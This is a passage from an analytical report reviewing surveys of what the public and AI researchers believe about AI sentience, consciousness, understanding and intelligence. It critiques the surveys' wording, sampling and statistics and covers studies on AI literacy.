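The 2026 figures for harm and the moral circle come from *Americans Don't Think Sentient AI Should Have Rights, Increasingly Hate It* (Gault, 2026), whose wording does not always match the questionnaire. Gault writes that more than 82 percent believed sentient machines will be harmful to humans, but the questionnaire's three items on harm are that robots/AIs "may be harmful" to the respondent personally, to people in the USA and to future generations. The 82 percent most likely belongs to the last of these. It is easier to agree that something may do harm than that it will. The article also reports low support for granting legal rights "to AI", although the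 questionnaire's statement covers only sentient AIs.

The 75 percent of Americans who thought in 2021 that sentient AIs deserved respect is also a share of only those who gave an opinion. On average, 17 percent of respondents had no opinion on the statements about how people should treat sentient AIs. If that rate held for the statement about respect, about 62 percent of the whole sample agreed with it. Pauketat and colleagues add that people tend to agree with survey statements, and that a questionnaire entirely about sentient AI may suggest to them that it is possible. Both effects could inflate every percentage in the table. They matter less for the trend, because a bias of constant size cancels out when researchers subtract one wave from another.

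Belief that sentient AI exists hardly changed, so it does not explain the fall in moral concern. The survey's statements on moral concern are about what sentient AIs would deserve, so a person can agree with them while thinking that none exist. Pauketat, who led the survey, thinks people are reacting against the moral inclusion of sentient AIs "as if they were already here". Anthis, a co-founder of the institute, mentions low-quality AI content, data centers and job losses. Both accounts fit the trend, though the survey was not designed to test either. In 2021, people who were more cautious about developing sentient AI did not show less moral consideration for it, which is some evidence against a simple trade-off between fear and sympathy.

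### Whether the rise in 2023 was real

AIMS respondents also rate how far current robots/AIs experience emotions, have feelings, think analytically and are rational, each on a scale from 0 ("not at all") to 100 ("very much"). The Sentience Institute says that more people saw AI as having emotions and feelings in 2023 than in 2021, and that by 2026 this had fallen back to the 2021 level. The rise needs explaining only if it is larger than sampling error. If it is, ChatGPT may have impressed people at first, and the effect may have worn off as they got used to it.

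*Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) Survey* (Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis, 2023) compared 93 results from 2021 with those from 2023. Even if nothing had changed, about five of the 93 comparisons would have passed the usual 5 percent significance test by chance, so the researchers applied a correction that limits the expected share of false positives among significant results. Nine comparisons remained significant, including the average of the four capacity ratings, and the report highlights the rating for analytical thinking. Perceived threat and the estimated likelihood of sentient AI within 100 years also rose.

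The evidence about feelings is weaker. *What Do People Think about Sentient AI?* (2024) reports *p* < .001 for the increases in emotions and feelings, which would make them very unlikely to be luck. Yet its published means and standard errors put both increases at only about two standard errors, which corresponds to a *p*-value of about .05. In the usual form of the correction, nine significant results out of 93 imply a cut-off of roughly:

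(9/93) × .05 ≈ .0048

A result needs to be about 2.8 standard errors from zero to meet that cut-off, so an increase of two standard errors would not meet it. There is therefore better evidence that people came to see AI as more analytical than that they came to see it as more emotional.

If the 2023 sample happened to include unusually generous raters, we would expect later ratings to be lower even if nobody had changed their mind. Readers can rerun the test to check whether ratings of AI feelings really rose, because the answers from the earlier waves are public in the data set *Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) Survey*. A higher average also doesn't show that "more people" saw feelings in AI, since the average also rises when people who already saw them give higher ratings.

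### Whether AI could ever be conscious

People who deny that today's AI is conscious may still think a future system could be. In PRISM's podcast interview *A Future with Digital Minds?*, Caviola said only about 23 percent of ordinary people think AI consciousness is possible even in principle. Other surveys seem to contradict this. In the 2024 AIMS survey, 35 percent answered yes when asked whether it "could ever be possible for robots/AIs to be sentient", 25 percent answered no and 40 percent were not sure. *What Do People Think about Sentient AI?* reports a similar split in earlier data, with 38 percent answering yes and 24 percent no. In *Subjective Experience in AI Systems*, 838 US adults gave a median chance of 30 percent that AI with subjective experience would exist by 2034, and 60 percent that it would by 2100.

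Most of the 77 percent not counted in Caviola's figure are more likely to be undecided than to think conscious AI is impossible. If they all thought it impossible and answered consistently, they would put the chance at zero for every year, and the median for 2100 would be zero instead of 60 percent. The samples and definitions differ, but probably not by enough to explain that gap. The AIMS answers also suggest that many people are undecided, since "not sure" was the most common one.

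Answers also depend on the format of the question. Someone who has never considered whether a machine could feel may hesitate to say "yes, it is possible", because that sounds like taking a philosophical position. Asked for a percentage, the same person may say 50 or 60 just to express doubt. A question about dates pushes answers further towards belief. The median guess in the 2023 AIMS wave was that AI would be sentient in five years, but this excluded everyone who said it never would be and counted those who thought it already was as zero years. Pauketat and colleagues had found in the first wave that people sounded much less certain when choosing between yes, no and not sure than when estimating likelihoods or years.

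Caviola also attributes Colombatto and Fleming's 67 percent partly to people with only slight doubts, and recommends having participants rate other beings for comparison. Participants did this in *Public Skepticism about AI Consciousness*, a set of experiments with 3,455 people that Caviola ran with Ali Ladak. By Caviola's account, participants in the main experiment rated how far each being had real feelings, from 0 to 100. They rated a human close to 100, a chimpanzee slightly lower, an ant at perhaps 45 and ChatGPT at perhaps 10. They also imagined meeting Emma, an AI colleague in the year 2100 who behaves exactly like a human on a video call, and rated Emma only a little above ChatGPT.

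The Emma scenario tests belief "in principle" better than a question about ChatGPT does, because people can't doubt Emma on the grounds that the technology is still crude. Some participants read that all experts agreed Emma was conscious, that they had formed a strong bond with Emma over a year, that Emma was an exact digital copy of a human brain, and that Emma had a lifelike body. Their average rating for Emma was still only as high as the rating for the ant. However, many people rated the advanced systems very low and many others rated them very high, so the average may not describe either group well. Caviola also warns that people are bad at predicting how they would feel about a technology they have never encountered.

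### Who attributes more

People who see minds in many nonhuman things might be expected to see one in a chatbot. In 2010, Waytz and colleagues published the Individual Differences in Anthropomorphism Questionnaire (IDAQ) to measure this tendency. Questions of this type cover how far the average robot has consciousness, a cheetah experiences emotions or the ocean has consciousness. A person's high total suggests a general readiness to see minds rather than an opinion about one machine. *Inducing language models to assert their own consciousness restores human beliefs* (2026) describes an experiment in which language models answered 15 such questions, five each about technology, animals and other parts of nature, on a scale from 0 ("Not at All") to 10 ("Very Much").

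Such a score is less useful for explaining beliefs about AI when its items ask about AI. AIMS uses a short version with four items, all about technology, such as "To what extent does the average AI have intentions?" A person who scores high on these has already attributed mental states to AI, so using the score to explain why they do is close to circular. Questions about cheetahs and oceans avoid this problem. If people who see a mind in the ocean also see one in ChatGPT, their view of ChatGPT probably comes partly from a general habit of seeing minds in things.

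Although its items were so close to the subject, anthropomorphism predicted moral consideration less strongly and less consistently in the 2021 wave than techno-animism, the belief that artificial things can have spirits. AIMS measures this belief with two statements, one of which is "Artificial beings contain a spirit." Moral consideration is a group of six measures that includes ratings of AI's mental capacities but also covers support for protecting sentient AIs. Exposure to stories, news and other information about AI predicted five of the six, while owning a robot or AI device predicted none. These are correlations, and people who already care about artificial minds may read more about them.

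The 2024 wave allows a comparison between two kinds of sample, because Pauketat and colleagues gave the survey both to the usual representative sample and to 1,510 people from Prolific, the online panel that Colombatto and colleagues used for their follow-up.

| | Representative sample | Prolific sample |
|---|---|---|
| Has had a conversation with a robot or AI | 29% | 64% |
| Has no religion, or is agnostic or atheist | 22% | 36% |
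| Says some existing AI is sentient | 17% | 11% |
| Says no existing AI is sentient | 45% | 64% |
| Says sentient AI could ever be possible | 35% | 41% |
| Average rating of AI's mental capacities (0 to 100) | 46 | 41 |

Prolific members were more certain than the other sample that today's AI is not sentient, but more open to the possibility that a future AI could be. The panel therefore understated belief in conscious AI, contrary to the worry that online panels exaggerate it because their members use more AI. People with more exposure to AI rated its mental capacities higher, so the Prolific members' greater exposure should have raised their average rating. Instead, their average was about 5 points lower than the other sample's, and the gap would have been about 7 points if the two samples had matched on the characteristics the researchers modelled. Reweighting the panel would not have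 corrected this, because something unmeasured makes people who join Prolific more sceptical.

This comparison cannot show whether religion explains the gap between the samples. The more sceptical sample was less religious, but the two also differed in education, income and politics. The comparison also cannot show whether men and women hold different views. Sex contributed almost nothing to the gap because both samples were about half female, and that would be true even if men and women differed sharply.

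Claims about the young often come from polls of young people alone. Futurism reported on a poll of 2,000 members of Generation Z, born between 1997 and 2012, in which a quarter said they believe AI is "already conscious". The poll was run by EduBirdie, a paper-writing service. The figure is higher than the 17 percent in AIMS, but the two surveys used different wording, samples and answer options, and EduBirdie asked nobody older. Caviola lists age among the differences that researchers should look for, but leaves open the direction of the difference. Finding it would require a survey that asks people of all ages the same question.

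The Polish survey is weak evidence that Poles are readier than Americans to see consciousness in a chatbot. The share who attributed at least some consciousness to ChatGPT was 7 points higher in that survey than in the 2023 American sample, but the American samples of 2023 and 2024 differed by 10 points. Stronger evidence would require matched samples in both countries, surveyed at the same time and with a checked translation.

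## What AI researchers and other specialists believe

News reports often say that ordinary people see a mind in a chatbot, while experts know there is none. A fair test would put the same questions to both groups at the same time, as one survey team did in May 2024. Most other surveys of specialists left out the public and covered different capacities, and each dealt with the AI systems of its own year. "Expert" can also mean someone who builds AI, studies minds or makes forecasts for a living, and these groups may disagree.

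### Whether a language model could understand language

In 2022, specialists in natural language processing (NLP), the branch of computing that deals with human language, were almost evenly split on whether a language model could ever understand language. *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (Michael, Holtzman and colleagues, 2022) surveyed them in May and June, a few months before ChatGPT appeared. Of those who took a side, 51 percent agreed that "some generative model trained only on text" could, "given enough data and computational resources", "understand natural language in some non-trivial sense".

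The statement covers any possible model, including models nobody had built yet, so a respondent could agree with it while thinking that GPT-3 understood nothing. Michael and colleagues deliberately left "understand" undefined and told respondents to use the word as they thought the field should use it. Many commented that this made the questions harder, but only 3 to 5 percent dismissed them as ill-posed.

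Agreement rose to 67 percent when the model could also learn from sources such as images and sensors. Some respondents evidently thought that text alone cannot connect words to what they refer to, which is the concern behind Bender and Koller's octopus thought experiment. Only 36 percent agreed that text-only tests could measure a model's understanding. So at least about 15 percent must have thought that a model could learn to understand from text but that text-only tests could not measure that understanding. They must believe either that a proper test involves more than text or that understanding does not depend on test performance.

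The analysis covered 327 people, about 5 percent of the 6,323 who qualified by co-writing at least two recent papers at venues of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), the field's main professional body. Michael and colleagues recruited respondents through the ACL mailing list, Twitter, Slack channels, flyers and stickers at a conference in Dublin, and personal emails to 568 prolific authors, and donated $10 to charity for each response. More respondents heard about the survey on Twitter than anywhere else.

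This recruitment brought in too many Americans. People in the United States made up 58 percent of the sample but only 35 percent of ACL members, and they agreed with the text-only statement about twice as often as people in Europe, by 61 percent to 31. A rough correction is possible. If *x* is the rate of agreement outside the United States, then:

0.51 = (0.58 × 0.61) + 0.42*x*, so *x* ≈ 0.37

With the ACL's share of Americans, overall agreement would have been:

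(0.35 × 0.61) + (0.65 × 0.37) ≈ 0.45

ACL members and recent authors are slightly different populations, and the survey reached too few people in Asia, so 45 percent is only an indication. Still, the survey could easily have found a slim majority against machine understanding instead of for it.

Men agreed more often than women (58 percent to 37). The sample had roughly the same balance of men and women as the ACL, so this gap does not distort the total. The gap may reflect a wider difference of opinion about language, since women were also more likely than men (65 percent to 42) to say that some important problems will require explicit representations of linguistic structure. This suggests less confidence in what a model can learn from raw text.

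### Whether current systems are intelligent

In a survey of researchers by Højer, Jakobsen and colleagues (2025), only 29 percent agreed that current LLM-based systems are intelligent, and 40 percent thought that future systems based on similar technology would be. Respondents also ticked which items on a list they considered intelligent, and LLM chatbots ranked between ants and amoebas. *Research Community Perspectives on "Intelligence" and Large Language Models* reports complete answers from 303 people in NLP, machine learning, neuroscience, cognitive science and other fields. They responded between November 2024 and January 2025, when OpenAI already offered GPT-4 and its o1 "reasoning" models. The team recruited them through Bluesky, LinkedIn, seven mailing lists and its own networks.

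About 56 percent of students and 48 percent of postdocs called current systems intelligent, compared with 23 percent of senior researchers. The student and postdoc groups were probably small. The overall figure was 29 percent, so if everyone else agreed at the senior rate, students and postdocs made up only about a fifth of the sample, or some 60 people. The link with career stage is also statistically modest (*p* = .033), and Højer and colleagues tested many such links.

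Differences between fields were clearer (*p* = .001). Agreement was lowest in computational linguistics, at about 14 percent, and reached about 45 percent in cognitive science and computational social science. Human-computer interaction was the only field with a majority in favour, but it had just eight respondents. Højer and colleagues count respondents who gave "AI" as their field among the most sceptical, but 27 percent of these respondents agreed, close to the 29 percent overall.

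Survey respondents saw 13 possible criteria of intelligence and ticked those that systems such as ChatGPT lack. Only 36 percent ticked "language understanding". Since 71 percent denied that these systems are intelligent, at least 35 percent denied it without ticking that criterion. These researchers seem to think that intelligence requires something else. More than half of all respondents thought that current systems lack reasoning, generalization and adaptability, the criteria that respondents most often considered essential.

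The questions in the two surveys differ too much to show that opinion has changed since the even split of 2022, although Højer and colleagues take the 36 percent as a sign that it has. In 2022, respondents judged whether some text-only model could ever understand. The later question was about existing products, and ChatGPT by then accepted images as well as text. A linguist who believes that a large enough text-only model could understand, but that ChatGPT falls short, would count as a believer in the first survey and a doubter in the second without having changed their mind. Another could deny that a text-only model could ever understand and still attribute understanding to one that also accepts images.

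An unticked box is also weak evidence that a respondent thinks current systems have the property in question. ChatGPT has no body, yet 47 percent of respondents did not tick "embodiment" as something that current systems lack. Some may have skipped properties they considered irrelevant to intelligence, and others may have been unsure. The 64 percent who left "language understanding" unticked probably include many such people, so the result does not show that nearly two-thirds of researchers think LLMs understand language. Repeating the 2022 statement word for word would be a better way to find out whether opinion has changed.

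### The same questions for researchers and the public

*Subjective Experience in AI Systems* reports a May 2024 survey that allows a direct comparison between 582 AI researchers and 825 US adults recruited through Prolific (excluding 12 who failed an attention check and one who left early). The questionnaire's examples of current models were ChatGPT, Claude, Google's Bard/Gemini, DALL-E and Midjourney. Some respondents estimated the probability that an AI system with subjective experience would exist by each of three dates, and nearly all estimated the probability that none ever would.

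| Median chance that AI with subjective experience | AI researchers | US public |
|---|---|---|
| Exists in 2024 | 1% | 5% |
| Will exist by 2034 | 25% | 30% |
| Will exist by 2100 | 70% | 60% |
| Will never exist | 10% | 25% |

Judging by their median answers, both groups thought it unlikely that such a system already existed, but more likely than not that one would exist by the end of the century. Their timelines did not differ significantly, though the public thought it more likely that such a system would never exist. Opinions varied widely within each group. For 2100, a quarter of the researchers gave a chance of 30 percent or less and another quarter gave 95 percent or more. If every answer above the minimum counted as belief, as in the ChatGPT headlines, at least half the researchers would also count as believing that such a system existed in 2024.

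Earlier in the survey, respondents had given the first year in which an AI system was more likely than not to have each of eight capacities. They could choose 2024, 2034, "2100 or later" or "never".

| Capacity | Already by 2024: researchers | Already by 2024: public | Never: researchers | Never: public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | 40% | 59% | 1% | 6% |
| Perception and awareness | 41% | 25% | 2% | 18% |
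| Motivation and action | 26% | 14% | 6% | 27% |
| Subjective experience | 17% | 18% | 12% | 24% |
| Pleasure or pain | 11% | 6% | 21% | 47% |
| Free will | 10% | 10% | 25% | 35% |
| Self-awareness | 8% | 11% | 14% | 31% |
| Emotions | 6% | 5% | 26% | 52% |

The public was much more likely than AI researchers to say that AI is already intelligent, but this is the only result that fits well with the claim that experts deny what the public believes. The two groups were about equally likely to attribute subjective experience to AI, and the researchers were more likely to attribute perception and motivation to it. About half of the public said that AI will never feel pleasure, pain or emotion, compared with a quarter or less of the researchers.

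The public sample came from Prolific, whose members were more sceptical about sentient AI than a representative sample in the AIMS comparison. A representative sample might therefore have scored slightly higher than the researchers on subjective experience. That difference would still be much smaller than the contrast in the headlines.

AI researchers and the public also misjudge each other's views. The researchers' median guess of the chance the public would give for 2034 was 50 percent, but the public's actual median was 30. The public's median guess for AI researchers was also 50 percent, twice the true figure. The researchers overestimated their own colleagues' answers too, so they were not singling out the public as gullible.

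### Jobs that seem to need a feeling mind

The two groups disagreed more about whether an AI would need subjective experience to match a skilled human at certain tasks. Respondents answered this question for each of 13 tasks.

| Task | Needs subjective experience: researchers | Needs subjective experience: public |
|---|---|---|
| Serve as a therapist | 43% | 68% |
| Act as a fair judge | 33% | 61% |
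| Write a complex book | 34% | 56% |
| Make a film that resonates | 30% | 51% |
| Act as a teacher | 23% | 38% |
| Develop a scientific theory | 25% | 31% |
| Chat convincingly online | 21% | 31% |
| Accumulate vast wealth | 10% | 20% |

None of the 13 tasks had a majority of researchers who thought it required experience, although a sizeable minority thought that a good therapist has to feel. This difference from the public should matter as AI improves. Someone who thinks that therapy requires experience, and then meets an AI that does it as well as a skilled human, has to conclude that the AI feels, deny that it is really that good, or give up the belief. A person who never thought experience necessary can accept the AI's skill without attributing experience to it. Better AI might therefore increase attributions of experience more among the public than among researchers, but the flat AIMS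 trend shows no sign of this yet.

The public and AI researchers also rated how much various opinions should count in determining whether an AI has subjective experience. Both groups put technical AI researchers, neuroscientists and psychologists near the top. But 48 percent of the public and 34 percent of AI researchers rated the AI system's own opinion as very or extremely important, even though it is weak evidence of feeling.

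### What each group wants done

AI researchers and the public disagreed most clearly about regulation. The table gives the shares who agreed and disagreed with each statement about AI systems with subjective experience; the rest were neutral or did not know.

| Statement | Researchers: agree / disagree | Public: agree / disagree |
|---|---|---|
| Developers should put safeguards in place now | 68% / 20% | 85% / 4% |
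| Governments should pass regulation now | 41% / 40% | 66% / 17% |
| Developers should never build such systems | 17% / 59% | 41% / 31% |
| Governments should ban such systems | 15% / 66% | 31% / 41% |
| Such systems would be more dangerous to humanity | 46% / 25% | 59% / 14% |

AI researchers and the public made similar forecasts, so the public's greater caution can't come from expecting conscious AI sooner. It may come from seeing such systems as more dangerous, or from having less to lose if a government restricts the work. The item on safeguards did not specify whom they would protect, so agreement may reflect concern for people, for the AI or for both.

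Public support for a ban was far lower than the majorities AIMS has found. Excluding neutral and undecided respondents, much as AIMS excludes people with no opinion, would raise support only to about 43 percent. Different wording and the Prolific sample may explain the rest of the gap.

The two groups were closer on moral status. About 46 percent of researchers and 43 percent of the public agreed that society should protect the welfare of AI with subjective experience for its own sake. For AI *without* subjective experience, 22 percent of the public and 12 percent of researchers agreed. Some people evidently want to protect AI even if it feels nothing, so support for AI welfare does not reliably indicate a belief that AI has feelings.

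In an experiment within the survey, safeguards had a large effect on support for an AI project. Respondents imagined working at a company and believing that its largest AI model had developed subjective experience. Those who read that nothing was in place to prevent painful experiences rated their support about one point lower on a five-point scale than those who read that there were safeguards.

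### Philosophers, consciousness scientists and forecasters

AI researchers know how the systems work but are not usually specialists in consciousness. The survey team reports that its main finding, that respondents think conscious AI is unlikely now but possible later, broadly matches surveys of philosophers and consciousness scientists. Some of those surveys date from 2018 to 2020, so the people who took them were judging AI as it was before ChatGPT.

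In *Futures with Digital Minds*, Caviola and Saad (2025) surveyed 67 specialists of several kinds in February and March 2025 about "digital minds". They defined these as computer systems with a capacity for subjective experience, including simulated brains. The median estimate was 90 percent that digital minds are possible in principle and 73 percent that anyone will ever create one. The median estimate that one would exist was 4.5 percent by 2025, 20 percent by 2030, 50 percent by 2050 and 65 percent by 2100.

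| Expertise | Respondents | Median chance of a digital mind by 2040 |
|---|---|---|
| Digital-minds research | 18 | 50.5% |
| AI research and policy | 18 | 50% |
| Philosophy, cognitive science and other academic fields | 20 | 35% |
| Professional forecasting | 7 | 15% |
| No specific expertise | 4 | 31.5% |

Many who thought digital minds possible believed that experience depends on how a system is organised, whatever it is made of. Some defended this view with a thought experiment in which artificial parts gradually replace a conscious brain, each doing the same work as the part it replaces. The person would go on thinking and talking as before, so if experience depended on biology, it would have to fade or vanish without any change in the person's thinking. Defenders of the argument find this implausible. Sceptics replied that experience may need living tissue, or that a theory nobody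 has thought of yet may rule digital minds out.

The forecasts for specific years reflect more than views about consciousness, because many respondents lowered their estimates to allow for a catastrophe that might stop anyone from creating a digital mind. Someone who thinks AI could easily be conscious but civilisation may not last could therefore give the same number for 2100 as someone who doubts machine consciousness but is optimistic about civilisation.

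Nobody can yet check which specialists are right. *AI and Consciousness* (2026) argues that science cannot currently settle whether AI has subjective experience, since researchers remain unsure even about some humans, such as patients with disorders of consciousness. Scientists have no consensus on whether a machine could ever be conscious, so there is no agreed expert position for the public to contradict.

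### Self-selection, research agendas and definitions

People who study digital minds probably chose the subject because they take the possibility seriously, so a survey of them may overstate how likely other specialists think digital minds are, as Caviola and Saad themselves warn. However, Caviola said in the PRISM interview that the AI researchers in *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* gave similar answers, even though the team had found them through lists of publications.

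The similarity between the two surveys' results is less reassuring than it seems, because the surveys set different standards. Caviola and Saad counted only digital minds whose lives could go at least roughly as well or badly as a typical human's. Caviola told PRISM that the estimates would rise under a looser definition. If so, similar answers under the stricter standard suggest that the digital-minds sample was more inclined to believe in digital minds. The AI specialists in that sample also gave a 50 percent chance by 2040, while the median researcher from the publication lists gave a 50 percent chance by 2050, even with the looser definition. Self-selection would produce this difference, but the sample included only 18 AI specialists, so the evidence is not conclusive.

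Self-selection is a smaller concern in the survey of AI researchers. Only 6.2 percent of those who received an invitation took part, but the invitation offered $50 and described the topic only as AI, so an interest in machine consciousness is very unlikely to have attracted participants. Of those who started the survey, 86 percent finished it.

Researchers' answers also varied with their research aims. About 50 of Højer and colleagues' respondents said they aim to create intelligent technology, and they were more likely than others to call current systems intelligent. About 65 said they document or criticise technology's effects on society, and they were more likely to disagree strongly that current systems are intelligent. People may come to believe in what they work on, or choose work that suits what they already believe. These differences don't explain why most respondents were sceptical.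 Even if none of the critics called LLMs intelligent, only about 37 percent of the other respondents did.

AI researchers who use generative AI more tend to expect AI with subjective experience sooner. Those who used it more than once a day gave a median year of 2043 for a 50 percent chance of such AI, while those who had tried it once or twice and stopped gave 2088. Of the personal characteristics tested, which included age, gender, politics and religion, only frequency of use significantly predicted researchers' forecasts, and it did not predict the public's.

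Differing definitions of intelligence probably explain more of the disagreement between surveys. In a May 2024 survey, 40 percent of AI researchers said that AI was more likely than not already intelligent. Within a year, only 29 percent of respondents to a survey by Højer and colleagues called current systems intelligent, although the systems had improved. The first survey defined intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide variety of environments. In the second, respondents used their own definitions, and most had in mind generalization, adaptability and reasoning. Only 32 percent of the second survey's respondents thought that current systems fall short at achieving goals, so many might have answered differently under the first definition. The samples also differed, since many of Højer and colleagues' respondents work outside AI.

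Respondents also disagreed about what "consciousness" means. When asked which capacities it requires, only 53 percent of AI researchers and 51 percent of the public included subjective experience, which is what many philosophers mean by the word. Forecasts also changed when the question mentioned pain. A group of 254 AI researchers gave a median chance of 40 percent that AI able to suffer would exist by 2100, compared with the 70 percent for AI with subjective experience. The same survey could therefore be reported as showing that AI researchers expect conscious machines this century, or that they doubt machines will be able to suffer by then.

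## How technical knowledge and field experience change the judgment

AI literacy, self-rated knowledge and field experience are different things, but researchers sometimes measure one and draw conclusions about another. AI literacy is tested knowledge of how AI works, self-rated knowledge is a person's own estimate of that knowledge, and field experience is skill and practice in the work the AI is doing. A dietitian may see at once that a chatbot's meal plan would harm a patient without knowing how the chatbot works, while the engineer who built it may see nothing wrong with the plan. A journalist could quote either as an expert on whether AI understands nutrition.

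### Measuring what people know

A literacy test consists of questions with right answers. In a self-rating, people answer something like "How much do you know about AI technology?" and researchers accept the answer without testing it. Researchers usually measure field experience by job, qualifications or years in a profession, and occasionally by watching people work.

Self-rated knowledge of AI can have the opposite relationship with people's opinions from tested knowledge. The Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, compared Americans' views on regulation with their scores on a knowledge test. High scorers supported heavy regulation more strongly than low scorers. But people who claimed advanced or expert knowledge, used AI often or worked in the tech industry tended to hold views similar to low scorers'. From the self-ratings alone, readers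 could have concluded that knowing about AI makes people less worried about it. A poll on whether AI understands things could mislead readers in the same way.

Field experience doesn't substitute for AI literacy either. In *Limitations of the LLM-as-a-Judge Approach for Evaluating LLM Outputs*, Szymanski, Ziems and colleagues (2024) recruited ten clinical psychologists with an average of 15 years in the profession. None had used AI in their work, and they rated their familiarity with it at an average of 2.0 out of 5. If one of them denied that a chatbot understands depression, their clinical experience would be a reason to trust what they said about depression, but not any claim about what happens inside the chatbot.

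AI literacy tests also partly measure general knowledge. In one study from *Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity* (Tully, Longoni and Appel, 2025), scores on an AI literacy test correlated at .51 with scores on a quiz about history, biology, geography and literature. Researchers who don't measure both may attribute an effect of general knowledge to AI literacy.

### What people think happens inside a chatbot

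Almost half of Americans think that a chatbot looks up its answers. In August 2025, the Searchlight Institute and Tavern Research asked 2,301 US adults what AI is doing when it responds to a question. *How do people think AI works?* (2026), a reanalysis of the survey data, gives these results:

| What the AI is doing | Share who chose it |
|---|---|
| Looking up the exact answer in a database | 45% |
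| Guessing what words should come next, from patterns it learned | 28% |
| Following a script of prewritten responses | 21% |
| Passing on an answer that a human in the background writes | 6% |

The second answer is correct, but only 28 percent chose it. People who ruled out the hidden human and then guessed would have been right a third of the time. Regular users did no better, at 27 percent, so using a chatbot evidently teaches people little about how it produces a reply. Somewhat more of the public, 39 percent, knew that AI learns to write by reading huge amounts of text, and frequent users and college graduates were more likely than others to know this. A third thought that programmers wrote down the rules.

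The database answer has some basis, because many chatbots can look things up on the web, though they still generate their replies piece by piece. The survey offered no answer that covered both lookup and generation. An LLM without a search tool, however, cannot hold all of its training data. Gilestro points out in *The Mimicry Trap* that these models are orders of magnitude smaller than that data, too small to work as lookup tables.

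Beliefs about how a chatbot works matter most to people who judge understanding by a system's internal workings. Someone who thinks a chatbot retrieves stored answers is imagining something like LOOK-UP, the hypothetical program that predicts how objects fall from a table of past observations. The fifth of the public who think it follows a script are imagining something close to ELIZA. Either mechanism would be a good reason to deny that the chatbot understands, but both groups are wrong about how it works. If they learned that it composes new sentences from patterns it has learned, they might attribute more understanding to it, while someone who had imagined a sympathetic listener might attribute less. Better knowledge of AI therefore need not change everyone's judgment in the same direction. It may also have no effect. In *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental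 Capacities People Attribute*, a short video explaining next-word prediction did not change people's attributions.

Technical knowledge may make more difference when a chatbot produces nonsense. *How Students (Really) Use ChatGPT* (2025) describes research by Rapp, Di Lodovico and Di Caro on how people interpret these replies. Users with a computer-science background or a lot of practice with LLMs treated an unpredictable reply as an error and carried on. Novices thought the model had acted of its own accord, which they found uncanny and frightening. This suggests that novices attribute more agency to the model, though not necessarily more understanding. But the comparison groups people with computer-science backgrounds and heavy users together, so it cannot show whether training or practice made the difference.

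Technical training does not eliminate informal theories either. According to *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026), researchers and policymakers can hold a technical account and an intuitive one at the same time, as ordinary users do. The AI researchers surveyed in 2024, who would presumably do well on any AI literacy test, were about as likely as the public to say that AI already had subjective experience.

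### AI literacy and the wish to use AI

Most people expect those who know more about AI to want to use it more. Tully and colleagues asked 432 people in four groups: X users, LinkedIn users, business students and Prolific members. In each group, between 64 and 74 percent made this prediction. The researchers also asked 36 executives at a large European insurance company which customers they would target for AI products, and all of them chose those with higher AI literacy.

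Tully and colleagues then ran seven studies and mostly found the opposite. They used two literacy tests, one with 25 multiple-choice questions and one with 17 questions. The researchers developed the longer test from teaching materials and earlier scholarship, with feedback from data scientists, programmers and ChatGPT. Claude and ChatGPT wrote the shorter one to match a published list of 17 AI competencies. In a sample representative of US adults, the median score on the longer test was 13 out of 25.

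The last column of the table puts the results on a common scale. It converts each published test statistic *t*, with its degrees of freedom *df*, into a correlation:

*r* = *t* / √(*t*² + *df*)

A negative correlation means that people with lower literacy were more receptive to AI.

| Study | Sample | Measure of receptivity | Correlation with AI literacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27 countries | Share agreeing with four favourable statements about AI products | −.60 |
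| 2 | 234 undergraduates | Willingness to use a chatbot for four writing assignments | −.23 |
| 3 | 401 online workers | Use of five kinds of AI tool in the past six months | −.28 |
| 4 | 1,006 US adults | Preference for AI over a human on five tasks | −.32 |
| 5 | 1,000 Prolific members | Agreement with the four statements from Study 1 | −.07 |
| 6 | 1,099 online workers | Preference for AI over a human on 26 tasks | −.19 |
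| 7 | 1,006 consumer-panel members | Preference for AI over a human on ten tasks | Negative or positive, depending on the tasks |

The largest correlation, from Study 1, is the least informative about individuals because it compares countries. Tully and colleagues measured each country's AI literacy with an index of AI "talent", which combines AI-related job titles, coursework and online programming activity. But a country can have many AI engineers and a public that knows little about AI. Rich countries also tend to have more engineers, and controlling for life expectancy, education and income together reduced the estimated effect by about two-fifths.

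Among individuals, the link between literacy and preference for AI is modest. In Study 4, people who scored one standard deviation (about five questions) lower on the literacy test leaned toward AI almost half a point more on a seven-point scale. Literacy accounted for about 10 percent of the variation in preferences in that study, but only half a percent in Study 5.

To explain the link, Tully and colleagues propose that people who do not know how AI works find it magical. They asked participants how far they agreed with statements such as "Artificial intelligence seems like wizardry." Lower scorers agreed more, and people who saw AI as more magical were more receptive to it. In Study 5, lower scorers also reported more awe, such as goosebumps at the thought of AI. Study 4 used a mediation analysis, which estimates how much of a link runs through an intermediate step. The total effect was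 −.10 scale points per test question, and the part that ran through seeing AI as magical was between −.01 and −.03, or roughly 10% to 30% of the link. This kind of analysis cannot prove that people saw AI as magical before they wanted the product.

As part of their proposed mechanism, Tully and colleagues write that people with lower AI literacy are more likely to believe that AI has humanlike attributes when it performs a task that seems to need them. Their example is someone who sees AI predict how funny a joke is and concludes that it has a sense of humour. Yet none of the seven studies reports a rating of whether AI has a sense of humour, feelings, beliefs or an understanding of anything. The nearest measures concern magic and awe, and people can find something magical without thinking that it has a mind. The research therefore does not show that people who know less about AI think it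 understands.

In Study 5, people with *higher* literacy rated AI as more capable of tasks such as composing a song and piloting a plane, while people with lower literacy were more afraid of what AI would do to humanity. If understanding consists in performance, the more literate participants would probably have attributed more of it to AI, but if it requires something distinctively human, the theory implies that they would have attributed less. Tully and colleagues have published their data and materials, so another team could repeat one of the surveys and ask directly about understanding.

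Study 7 tested the theory by varying the tasks. Claude generated pairs of tasks from the same line of work, one needing attributes that people consider distinctively human and the other needing attributes that people think humans and AI share. For news reporting, the two tasks were writing an opinionated editorial and checking facts and sources. Each participant saw only one type of task. Scoring one standard deviation lower on the literacy test (about three questions out of 17) was associated with a preference for AI that was 0.35 points stronger for tasks needing attributes seen as distinctively human, but 0.24 points weaker for tasks needing attributes seen as shared.

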